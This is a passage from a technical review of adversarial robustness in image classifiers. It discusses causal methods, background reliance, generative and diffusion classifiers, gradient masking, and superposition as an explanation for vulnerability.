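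Zhang and colleagues place the causal arrows differently from Tang and colleagues. In Zhang's graph, style and label are independent until we fix the image. In Tang's, the confounder and the label correlate across the whole dataset, and fixing the confounder removes the misleading link. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) call a confounder "style" in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, so style affects the label in their graph but not in Zhang's.

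Tang and colleagues measure confounding as the difference

$$P(Y\mid X=x)-P(Y\mid do(X=x)),$$

where $do(X=x)$ means setting the image to $x$ rather than observing it. They assume that a small perturbation leaves the second term unchanged, so the whole effect of an attack is confounding. This makes every successful attack an example of confounding by definition. They also define $Y$ as the network's prediction, which depends only on the image it receives, so setting an image and observing it should give the same prediction. If $Y$ is instead the class of the photographed object, editing the photograph has no effect on it, and there is no causal effect to recover.

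They use an instrumental variable to remove confounding without observing the confounder. An instrumental variable is independent of the confounder and affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Suppose $x=c+r$ and $y=2x+3c$, where $c$ is the confounder and $r$ is the instrument. If $r$ is always 0, then $y=5x$, and the effect of $x$ appears to be 5. If $r$ instead changes from 0 to 1 while $c$ stays at 1, $x$ rises from 1 to 2 and $y$ rises from 5 to 7, which gives the true effect of 2.

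For images, their instrument is a mask that imitates the retina, keeping more detail near a chosen point than far from it. They apply masks with nine different centres and train the network so that its activations grow in proportion to how much of the image a mask reveals. They call evidence that scales this way causal because they assume that confounding patterns are local and scale unevenly. But a background could also pass this test, since a uniform sky becomes more visible as a mask reveals more of the image.

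*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) uses the change that an attack causes in a network's activations as its instrument. One small network learns to correct this change so that the classifier gives the right label, while another network distorts the change to make the correction fail. The "causal features" are the clean image's activations plus the learned correction. Computing them requires both the clean and the attacked image, so Kim and colleagues use them only in training, as a target for the activations of attacked images.

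An attacker computes the perturbation from the true label, so it is doubtful that the resulting change in activations is a valid instrument. To check that the change doesn't influence the prediction directly, Kim and colleagues fed it alone into the rest of the network. Accuracy was 0.0%, which they took as evidence that it doesn't. On CIFAR-10, however, an input with no information about the label should give an accuracy of about 10%. A score of zero means that the change consistently moves the prediction away from the true class.

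Both methods improved adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. HELP is a stronger variant of adversarial training.

| Basic training method | Added method | Network | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Tang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 43.2% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial training | Kim and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial training | Kim and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 45.6% | 49.5% |
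| HELP | Kim and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 50.3% | 51.3% |

The benefit of Kim's method is much smaller when the basic method is already good. Zhang's team got 49.6% from plain adversarial training with a WideResNet-34-10, four percentage points more than Kim's team got with the same architecture. Ordinary differences in training can therefore matter as much as the causal term.

Tang's gain is much larger, but the masks seem to provide most of it. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network scored 0% under AutoAttack. Training with the masks but without the causal loss raised this to 18.3%, and adding the loss raised it to 23.1%. The method did less well on the harder images of mini-ImageNet, a 100-class set of small photographs, where it scored 8.7% without adversarial training, while adversarial training alone scored 13.5%.

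One of Tang's CIFAR-10 results looks too good. Without adversarial training, the method reached 82.5% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack at a budget of 0.5, compared with 70.9% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues, a larger network. Perhaps the masks made it hard for the attack to find good perturbations. Tang and colleagues count AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, but it isn't designed for their masks. Kim's team used six standard attacks, none of which targets the causal term. Both methods therefore improve robustness to strong general attacks, but these results don't show that they would do so against attacks designed for them.

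### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that training networks to be less vulnerable to adversarial examples often increases their reliance on spurious cues. They present this as evidence against Zhang's explanation, because if this reliance made networks vulnerable, such training should reduce it.

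The theory concerns linear models that can use core features, which determine the outcome, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature. If a model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, its weight vector has an ℓ2 length of 1, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift its prediction by $\varepsilon$. If the model instead puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature, the length falls to 0.71 and the attacker can shift the prediction by only $0.71\varepsilon$. The spurious feature helps because the attacker has to spread the budget over both features.

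With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can shift the prediction by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 in both cases, so there is no benefit. But if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the core one, a weight of 1/3 on it is enough, and the attacker can shift the prediction by only $\varepsilon/3$. Adversarial training should then push the model toward the spurious feature. An image's background may be such a feature, because it covers much of the image and differs strongly between scenes.

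Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten with ℓ2 budgets and ten with ℓ∞ budgets. One test compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ℓ2 networks lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than ordinary networks did, but only five of the ℓ∞ networks did. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one. On birds pasted onto land or water, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks were more sensitive to an unusual background than ordinary networks were. The evidence that adversarial training increases sensitivity to backgrounds is strong for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training, the kind that most robustness benchmarks use.

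They also gave CIFAR-10 images a slight tint, mostly red for the first five classes and mostly green for the others. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the trained network was under attack. This shows that a spurious cue can make a network harder to fool. It doesn't show that the network would perform well without the tints, because the test images kept them.

Newer causal methods account for differences between backgrounds. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Many classes became harder to recognize, while others hardly changed or became easier. Their adversarial training method, HICAT, estimates whether each image's background is misleading and, if it is, subtracts more of the background's contribution from the class scores.

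On CIFAR-10, HICAT scored 54.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.10% for an earlier version that always subtracts the background's full contribution. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the figures were 42.85% and 41.70%. Luo and colleagues also ran attacks of up to 500 steps, and HICAT still outperformed the methods they compared it with. But these are standard attacks, and the improvement is small compared with the remaining gap to the 73.7% that Bartoldson's network reaches on CIFAR-10.

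HICAT's score also may not measure what Luo and colleagues intend. They compare a network's confidence in the true class on the whole image with its confidence on the background alone, and count the background as helpful or neutral if the whole image scores higher. But the whole image will score higher whenever the object adds any evidence, even if the background is misleading.

### Whether an invisible pattern is a style variable

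Moayeri and colleagues concede that the spurious cues they studied may differ from those that Zhang and colleagues blame. Replacing a grass background with sky changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, which an attacker limited to changing each pixel by 8/255 can't do. Zhang and colleagues accept that such attacks hardly alter style, and their graph represents the perturbation separately from style. Hua and colleagues, by contrast, assume that style information is the non-robust part of an image, and they list backgrounds, colours and camera angles among the features that may make networks vulnerable.

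A pattern can be fragile without being spurious, such as the trace in the weak pixels, which is a direct effect of the label. If Springer and colleagues are right that many fragile features respond to small parts of visible patterns, those features are effects of the object too. By contrast, a grassy background behind a cow is spurious but hard to reverse with a small change.

The two properties can also occur together. For example, Nakkiran describes a bluish tint that pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane". Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which both a geometric shape and coloured blocks predict the label. PGD fooled an ordinary network mainly by changing the blocks, but had to alter the shape to fool a network trained with their method. This shows that attacks can exploit spurious cues when a dataset provides convenient ones. Researchers could test this on real photographs by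 pairing every object with random backgrounds during training, then measuring whether the network becomes harder to fool with small perturbations.

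## Whether classifiers that model how images arise resist attack

If convolutional networks are easy to fool because their features fail to recover what produced an image, a classifier that models how images arise should be harder to fool. Kilbertus and colleagues proposed trying every possible cause of an image, which takes far too much computation, but a generative classifier does something similar with a learned model of images. Some of these classifiers resist attacks on handwritten digits well. They do less well on photographs, and several of their best scores were measured using attacks without exact gradients.

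### How a generative classifier decides

An ordinary (discriminative) classifier learns the probability of each label given an image. A generative classifier instead learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability that class $y$ would produce image $x$, and uses Bayes' rule to work back to the label. If the classes are equally common, it chooses the one that makes the image most probable. Most models represent the variation within a class by a latent code $z$, a list of numbers that stands in for causes such as slant and stroke width. The probability is then an average over all codes:

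$$p(x\mid y)=\int p(x\mid z,y)\,p(z\mid y)\,dz.$$

This integral is usually too costly to compute exactly, so each method approximates it differently.

A classifier that models how images arise has to account for the whole image. Adding a faint dog pattern to a picture of a cat should barely help an attacker, because the picture still lacks the shape of a dog. Resistance is not guaranteed, though, since the example with ten thousand weak pixels showed that an attacker can fool even a classifier that uses the true generative model. Only experiments can show how much a learned model helps on real images.

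### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Each has an encoder that turns an image into a code and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. The encoder is an ordinary feed-forward network that an attacker could fool, so they used it only in training. To classify an image, their method does the following for each digit:

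1. It tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the best one.
2. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It scores the digit by how well the decoded image matches the input.

The score is

$$\ell_y(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_y(z)-x\|_2^2-K(z)\Big],$$

where $G_y$ is the decoder for digit $y$, $\sigma$ sets how much mismatch the model tolerates, and $K(z)$ penalizes unusual codes. The digit with the highest score wins.

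Like the closest-rendering rule discussed earlier, this method is guaranteed to resist small perturbations. If we ignore the penalty, an attacker who wants to change the classification has to move the image by at least half the difference between its distance to the closest rendering of any wrong digit and its distance to the best rendering of the right one. With the penalty, the guaranteed distance averages 0.69 in ℓ2 over the MNIST test set. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best code.

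The table gives the accuracy remaining after the team ran all its attacks. The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels. "Black-and-white input" means the classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| The same type with black-and-white input | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
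| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Mądry's adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| The same with black-and-white input | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Analysis by synthesis did best under ℓ2 but kept only 8% accuracy under ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, far beyond the ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Rounding each pixel to black or white raised its ℓ∞ accuracy to 77%, but rounding alone took an ordinary network from 0% to 64%. Much of the gain therefore comes from MNIST pixels already being nearly black or white. The nearest-image classifier also beat Mądry's network under ℓ2, so comparing an image with whole examples helps even without a model of how images arise.

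The adversarial examples are better evidence that the analysis-by-synthesis model uses meaningful features. Many of the images that fooled it looked like something between the original digit and the digit the model mistook it for, whereas the perturbations that fooled Mądry's network were visible but made little sense to people. Schott and colleagues also started from noise and searched for images that each classifier would label with more than 90% confidence. The ordinary network and Mądry's both gave that confidence to unrecognizable images, but the analysis-by-synthesis model did not.

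### When an attack fails for lack of a gradient

The search over codes makes it hard to compute how a change in the image affects the final scores. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give their model an unfair advantage, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. This problem, known as gradient masking, has made many defences look stronger than they were.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an extreme case, a network that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero. Tiny changes to the image switch different activations on and off, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. In the developers' original tests on CIFAR-10, this design combined with adversarial training had 50.0% robust accuracy. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points lowered that accuracy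 to 0.16%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends testing a defence with an adaptive attack built only after the defence is complete. Schott's team designed one that finds the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way towards the model's rendering of that digit, and repeats. The classifier kept 85% accuracy against this attack when perturbations were measured by ℓ2 distance. The team also ran attacks that estimate gradients numerically, and the boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's final labels. Combining all the attacks lowered accuracy to 80%, so different attacks worked best on different images, and a new attack might lower it further.

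The same tests show that attacks relying on gradients can greatly overstate a discriminative network's robustness. Every ℓ2 attack that used gradients left Mądry's network with at least 88% accuracy, but the boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, cut it to 37%.

### Attacks on the encoder

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, showed why leaving out the encoder matters. They attacked variational autoencoders and a variant trained to produce sharper images. In their most effective attack, they took the code $z_t$ of a target image and looked for an altered image $x^*$ that minimized

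$$\lambda\|x-x^*\|_2+\|f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)-z_t\|_2,$$

where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder and $\lambda$ sets the cost of altering the image. With a zero as the target, almost all the attacked MNIST digits came out of the decoder as zeros. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect.

The average perturbation on MNIST had an ℓ2 length of 2.96, about twice the limit in Schott's test, so the changes were not especially subtle. On photographs of house numbers, the average length was 2.80, and the classifier labeled 11 of 12 altered examples as zeros. However, two of the 12 did look like zeros, and two more could pass for either a zero or the original digit.

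A network can therefore contain a good model of how images arise and still infer the wrong causes. The system would catch many of these mistakes if it compared the decoder's output with the input, since a picture of a zero is a poor match for a picture of a seven.

### Classifiers that use an encoder at test time

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) avoided the slow search by using an encoder to propose ten latent codes per class and weighting each code by how well it explains the image. They compared several designs that differ in how the image, the label and the latent code depend on one another.

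In the most robust design, the latent code is a common cause of the image and the label. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, this design kept 30.8% accuracy under PGD, but only 5.0% under a similar attack that adds momentum to the steps. A second test used a two-class task, planes against frogs from CIFAR-10, and included only images that all the classifiers had labelled correctly. With a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, the same design kept 65.6% accuracy under PGD and 37.6% with momentum.

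The designs in which the label causes the code, and through it the image, did much worse, keeping about 25% accuracy under PGD on planes and frogs. Under the anticausal account, these designs should have had the advantage because they follow the true direction of causation.

To check for gradient masking, Li's team attacked the classifiers using copies of them and using numerically estimated gradients. Both methods were less effective than attacks using the exact gradient, which is evidence against masking but doesn't rule out stronger attacks on the full system. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later used tailored attacks to circumvent thirteen defences, including this classifier. According to the paper, this defence was difficult to evaluate because it combined several models, random codes and a separate detection step.

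Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, added an explicit variable for manipulations. Their model has the form

$$p(x,y,z,m)=p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x\mid y,z,m),$$

where $z$ covers causes such as handwriting style and $m$ covers changes someone could impose, such as shifting or rotating the digit. During training on clean images, $m$ is fixed at zero. When altered images arrive, the model adjusts only the parts that depend on $m$, without needing labels.

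Training an ordinary network on digits shifted in one direction made it worse at classifying digits shifted in the other, but the causal model stayed robust to both. Adjusting the causal model on 1% of the shifted test images was enough for it to learn the shift. It also resisted one-step attacks and PGD on MNIST better than an ordinary network, and the adjustment raised its accuracy by a further 20 to 40 percentage points.

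The theory fits the attack results less well than the shift results. An adversarial perturbation depends on the true label and on the network under attack, and Zhang, Zhang and Li say their design does not cover such manipulations. The adjustment also has to learn from attacked images, which a defender may not have.

### From digits to photographs

Photographs vary in many more ways than digits, and early generative classifiers often misclassified them even without an attack. Schott's method reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and two of Li's designs scored below 50%.

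Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, traced part of the difficulty to the training objective. A generative model learns to assign the training images as high a probability as possible. Their model needed roughly 10,000 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 image, while knowing which of ten classes it belongs to saves at most 3.3 bits, so getting the class right barely improves the objective. Their model classified 56.8% of images correctly when they trained it this way, and about 84% when they added an ordinary classification loss.

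The classifier was then allowed to reject any image with an unusually low probability, and an attack counted as successful only if it caused a wrong label and escaped rejection. On MNIST, an adapted gradient attack with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 caused a wrong label every time but escaped rejection at most 17% of the time. The model's robustness there came mostly from detecting attacks rather than classifying the attacked digits correctly.

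On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack succeeded on every image with an ℓ2 budget of just 0.13, even though the rejection rule was strict enough to discard 21% of real test images. The gradient attack succeeded at most 6% of the time, a result that could have been mistaken for robustness on its own. On MNIST, the boundary attack never succeeded.

To explain the difference, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes. The blends of digits became improbable partway between the two originals, as they should. The blends of CIFAR-10 images were slightly more probable on average than real photographs, so an attacker could move from one class to another without the model rejecting the image. The same thing happened when they placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, although the model still classified 98% of those digits correctly. The failure thus comes from the amount of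 variation unrelated to the class, not from difficulty telling the classes apart.

A better model wouldn't necessarily solve this. Fetaya's team proved that a nearly perfect generative model can still be fooled, using two classes of points in $d$ dimensions:

- Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius $1+\Delta$, with a small share $\lambda_1$ inside the ball of radius 1.
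- Class 1 lies mostly between radius 2 and radius 3, with a much smaller share $\lambda_2$ inside the same ball.
- The model is exact for class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell.

For example, let $d=3072$, $\Delta=0.01$, $\lambda_1=10^{-3}$ and $\lambda_2=10^{-6}$. Inside the ball, class 0 is actually 1,000 times as likely as class 1. But the ball makes up only about $5\times10^{-14}$ of the volume over which the model spreads class 0, so the model makes class 1 about 19 million times as likely as class 0 there. Its average log-likelihood is still within about 0.01 of the best possible. An attacker can move almost any point of class 0 inwards by at most 0.01 and get a confident wrong answer. The model also gives the new point a higher probability than the original, so rejecting improbable inputs doesn't help.

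### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models are much better at modelling photographs. They learn to predict the noise that someone has added to an image. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned one into a classifier by asking which class label helps it predict the noise best. If $n$ is random noise and $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sigma_t n$ is the image at noise level $t$, the error for class $y$ is

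$$E_y(x)=\mathbb{E}_{n,t}\Big[w_t\,\|\hat n_\theta(x_t,t,y)-n\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $\hat n_\theta$ is the predicted noise and $w_t$ is a weight. This error approximates $-\log p(x\mid y)$, up to a constant, so Bayes' rule with equally common classes gives

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{-E_{y'}(x)}}.$$

Chen and colleagues calculated that an ideal diffusion model would have 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But their ideal model is fitted to both the training and test images, so classifying an attacked image amounts to comparing it with a stored collection that includes the clean original. The result shows that the images are far enough apart for this comparison to work, but it doesn't show that a model could learn to do it from the training images alone.

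The full method adds a cleaning step before classification. Without using a label, it changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the image more probable under the diffusion model. The table shows results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. SBGC and JEM are earlier generative classifiers, and the last row shows a discriminative network trained partly on images from a diffusion model.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
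|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Cleaning step with a discriminative classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Cleaning step with the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarial training for ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

SBGC is accurate on clean photographs but has no robustness, so using Bayes' rule is not enough to make a classifier robust. The plain diffusion classifier is much harder to fool, and its 35.94% accuracy under AutoAttack is fairly trustworthy because the attack can use its exact gradient. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports a similar result with a larger perturbation budget of 0.05. Its diffusion classifier kept 42.30% accuracy under PGD, while several undefended networks fell to zero.

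The 75.67% figure is less certain. Most of the improvement comes from cleaning the image, which works nearly as well with a discriminative classifier. Computing an exact gradient through all five cleaning steps took too much memory, so Chen's team used an approximate gradient that treats the cleaning as if it left the image unchanged. With a single cleaning step they could run both attacks, and accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate one. This is reassuring, but nobody knows whether the results would also be close with five steps.

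DiffPure, a related defence, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its developers reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *DiffAttack* (2023) explains that AutoAttack fails on such defences because gradients vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, take a lot of memory to compute, and vary from run to run because of the added noise. Chen and colleagues lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 44.53% by using exact gradients averaged over several runs. *ADBM* (2024) independently lowered it to 45.83%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness when evaluating such defences.

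Guarantees avoid the problem because they don't depend on an attack failing. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on how quickly a diffusion classifier's output can change. A version that classifies noisy copies of an image has certified accuracy above 80% on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, and above 70% for 0.5. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues scored about the same at these budgets, but only against the attacks they tried. The guarantee is strong evidence of robustness to small ℓ2 changes, but it doesn't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget. Adding noise can give discriminative classifiers guarantees too, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from modelling how images arise.

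By 2026, diffusion models had not replaced adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that all competitive networks on RobustBench still rely on it, and uses diffusion models to supply extra training images and internal representations for a discriminative network to imitate. Defences that clean images before classifying them also remained fragile against attacks outside the usual limits. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard ones against an attack that makes smooth, broad changes with no fixed ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for both, though TARO's own method held up much better.

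Generative classifiers may have a clearer advantage when backgrounds or other spurious cues change. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a generative classifier trained from scratch on photographs of faces performed better under such a change than a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet images. Good performance under these changes doesn't imply resistance to attacks on individual pixels, or vice versa.

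### Whether images determine their latent causes

A generative model can fit images perfectly without its codes matching the real causes. Suppose slant $s_1$ and stroke width $s_2$ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and the image is $x=g(s_1,s_2)$. Now define

$$u_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These mixtures are also independent and standard normal, and we can write the same image as a function of them. Both descriptions produce the same images with the same probabilities, so the causes are not identifiable, meaning that no number of independently drawn images can show which description is true.

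The same problem arises with any independent continuous causes, because we can convert them to normal ones by matching percentiles, mix them as above and convert them back. Identifying the causes takes further assumptions, such as a simple enough form for $g$, or different data, such as pictures of the same scene before and after one cause changes. Class labels help separate the object from everything else, but they don't separate slant from stroke width.

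Even perfect recovery would not guarantee robustness. Identifiability results often promise the causes only up to a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, and such a change can be as steep as we like. They also concern natural images, while an attacked image usually isn't one. Suppose every natural image has two pixels, $x=(s,0)$, and an encoder computes

$$\hat s=x_1+1000\,x_2.$$

The encoder recovers $s$ exactly from every natural image, but changing the second pixel by 0.001 changes its output by 1. A search for the closest rendering would still return $s$, because the natural image closest to $(s,\,0.001)$ is $(s,0)$. This may be why Schott's search worked better than an encoder, at least where a good model of the images was available.

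A robust classifier also doesn't have to recover all the causes. A linear classifier for Nakkiran's noisy black and white squares is robust without recovering any of the noise that helped produce the images. It only has to get the class right throughout the ε-ball. If "recovering the latent causes" means only that, the hypothesis nearly restates the definition of robustness. If it means recovering them on natural images, the two-pixel encoder is a counterexample.

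## The explanation from packing many features into few dimensions

Researchers call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has units. Like the two-pixel encoder, such a layer may work well on natural images but fail on images close to them. Natural images usually contain only a few of the features at a time, so the features rarely interfere with one another, but an attacker can make them interfere by changing many at once.

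### Superposition and interference

Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has the direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, the layer's activations are $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ perpendicular directions.

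The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart. Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5, so the readout of the first feature is

$$a_1-0.5\,a_2-0.5\,a_3.$$

If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readout is 1, as it should be. If only the second is present, the readout is −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. The layer can therefore handle three features with two units, as long as they rarely occur together.

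An attacker who can change the strength of each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the first and lower the other two. This moves the first feature's readout by $\varepsilon+0.5\varepsilon+0.5\varepsilon=2\varepsilon$, although the feature has changed by only $\varepsilon$. The sum is the same as in the linear argument, with overlaps between features in place of weights on pixels. It grows as more features are packed into the same number of dimensions. For 100 directions spread evenly through 20 dimensions, the same attack could move a readout by up to about $21\varepsilon$.

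*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements on their own. One network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

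The same paper reported preliminary evidence that superposition makes these small networks easier to attack. It is hard to establish whether this is also true of real networks, partly because nobody can list a real network's features. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular.

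### Changing superposition and robustness in a small network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. Their toy network takes 100 features, compresses them into 20 units and tries to rebuild them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

A negative $b$ lets the network suppress weak interference. The measure of superposition is the sum of the squared lengths of the 100 feature directions, divided by the number of units. A learned feature's direction has a length of about 1, so the result is roughly the number of learned features per unit.

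The first experiment varied superposition by training 30 networks on inputs in which each feature was present between 100% and 10% of the time. Rarer features lead a network to pack in more of them. The attack then changed each input by 10% of the average input length, in a direction chosen to make the reconstruction worse. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

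In the second experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs to make them more robust. These networks were less vulnerable and packed in fewer features per unit. Gorton and Lewis also compared one ordinary network closely with one robust network, and found about twice as much interference between features in the ordinary one.

Neither experiment changes only superposition. Making features rarer also changes the inputs, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the networks look more robust, because fewer ReLUs let a perturbation through. The robust networks were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number. The toy network also doesn't classify its inputs, so a successful attack produces a poor reconstruction rather than a wrong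 label.

### Reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition

For a real convolutional network, Gorton and Lewis needed a measure that doesn't require a list of features, so they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, here eight times as many as the layer has dimensions, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. If a layer packs in many overlapping features, a few directions should leave more of its activity unexplained.

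Gorton and Lewis used autoencoders to reconstruct the activations of ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, one normally and the others adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. For a fixed number of dictionary entries (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that adversarial training reduced superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

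One possible explanation is that adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, makes its activations vary in fewer directions. Eight dictionary entries would then reconstruct the activations more accurately, regardless of how much the features overlap within those directions. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations before training the autoencoders, but standardizing doesn't remove correlations between units.

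They also counted how many dictionary entries each image activated. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 on average and PGD examples 351. If an attack exploits interference, the count should rise, because the attacker has to change many features a little. But examples from the one-step attack activated only 128, and in the earlier stages PGD raised the count by 12% to 39%. Any unfamiliar image might also activate extra entries, so the counts would be more informative if compared with those for random noise of the same size.

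The ResNet18 evidence shows only that adversarial training changes something that may be superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy task that does have classes. Each input lists amounts of evidence for $k$ classes, and the true class is the one with the most total evidence. They can therefore recompute the true class after an attack and ignore any attack that changes it. The network compresses the input to $m$ numbers, $h=W_e x$, and gives class $c$ the score $w_c\cdot h$.

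An attacker who wants class $t$ to overtake class $s$ has to raise the difference between their scores. A perturbation $\delta$ changes that difference by $(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\delta$. For a given ℓ2 length, the best choice is therefore

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

In the trained networks, evidence for a class enters $h$ along roughly the same direction that the network uses to read it out. Under the formula, the attacker should therefore change the evidence for every class, including classes other than $s$ and $t$, in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with $w_t-w_s$.

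One of their examples places three classes in a plane, with directions $(0,1)$ for A, $(1,0)$ for B and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ for C. Suppose an input contains 0.5 units of evidence for A, 0.4 for B and none for C. The scores for A and B are then 0.5 and 0.4. Adding 0.08 units of evidence for C changes them to 0.443 and 0.457, so the network classifies the input as B, although the input still contains the most evidence for A. If the three directions were perpendicular, evidence for C would affect neither score. An attacker would then have to make the evidence for B exceed the evidence for A, which would make B the true class.

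PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula predicts. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Adding a ReLU to the two larger networks made almost no difference. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because, in a linear network, the formula is the gradient of a difference between two scores, which PGD follows by design. The formula would hold equally well if the directions were perpendicular.

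Changing the number of dimensions is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also make the task harder, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a network with 20 classes in five dimensions still had 33.5% robust accuracy.

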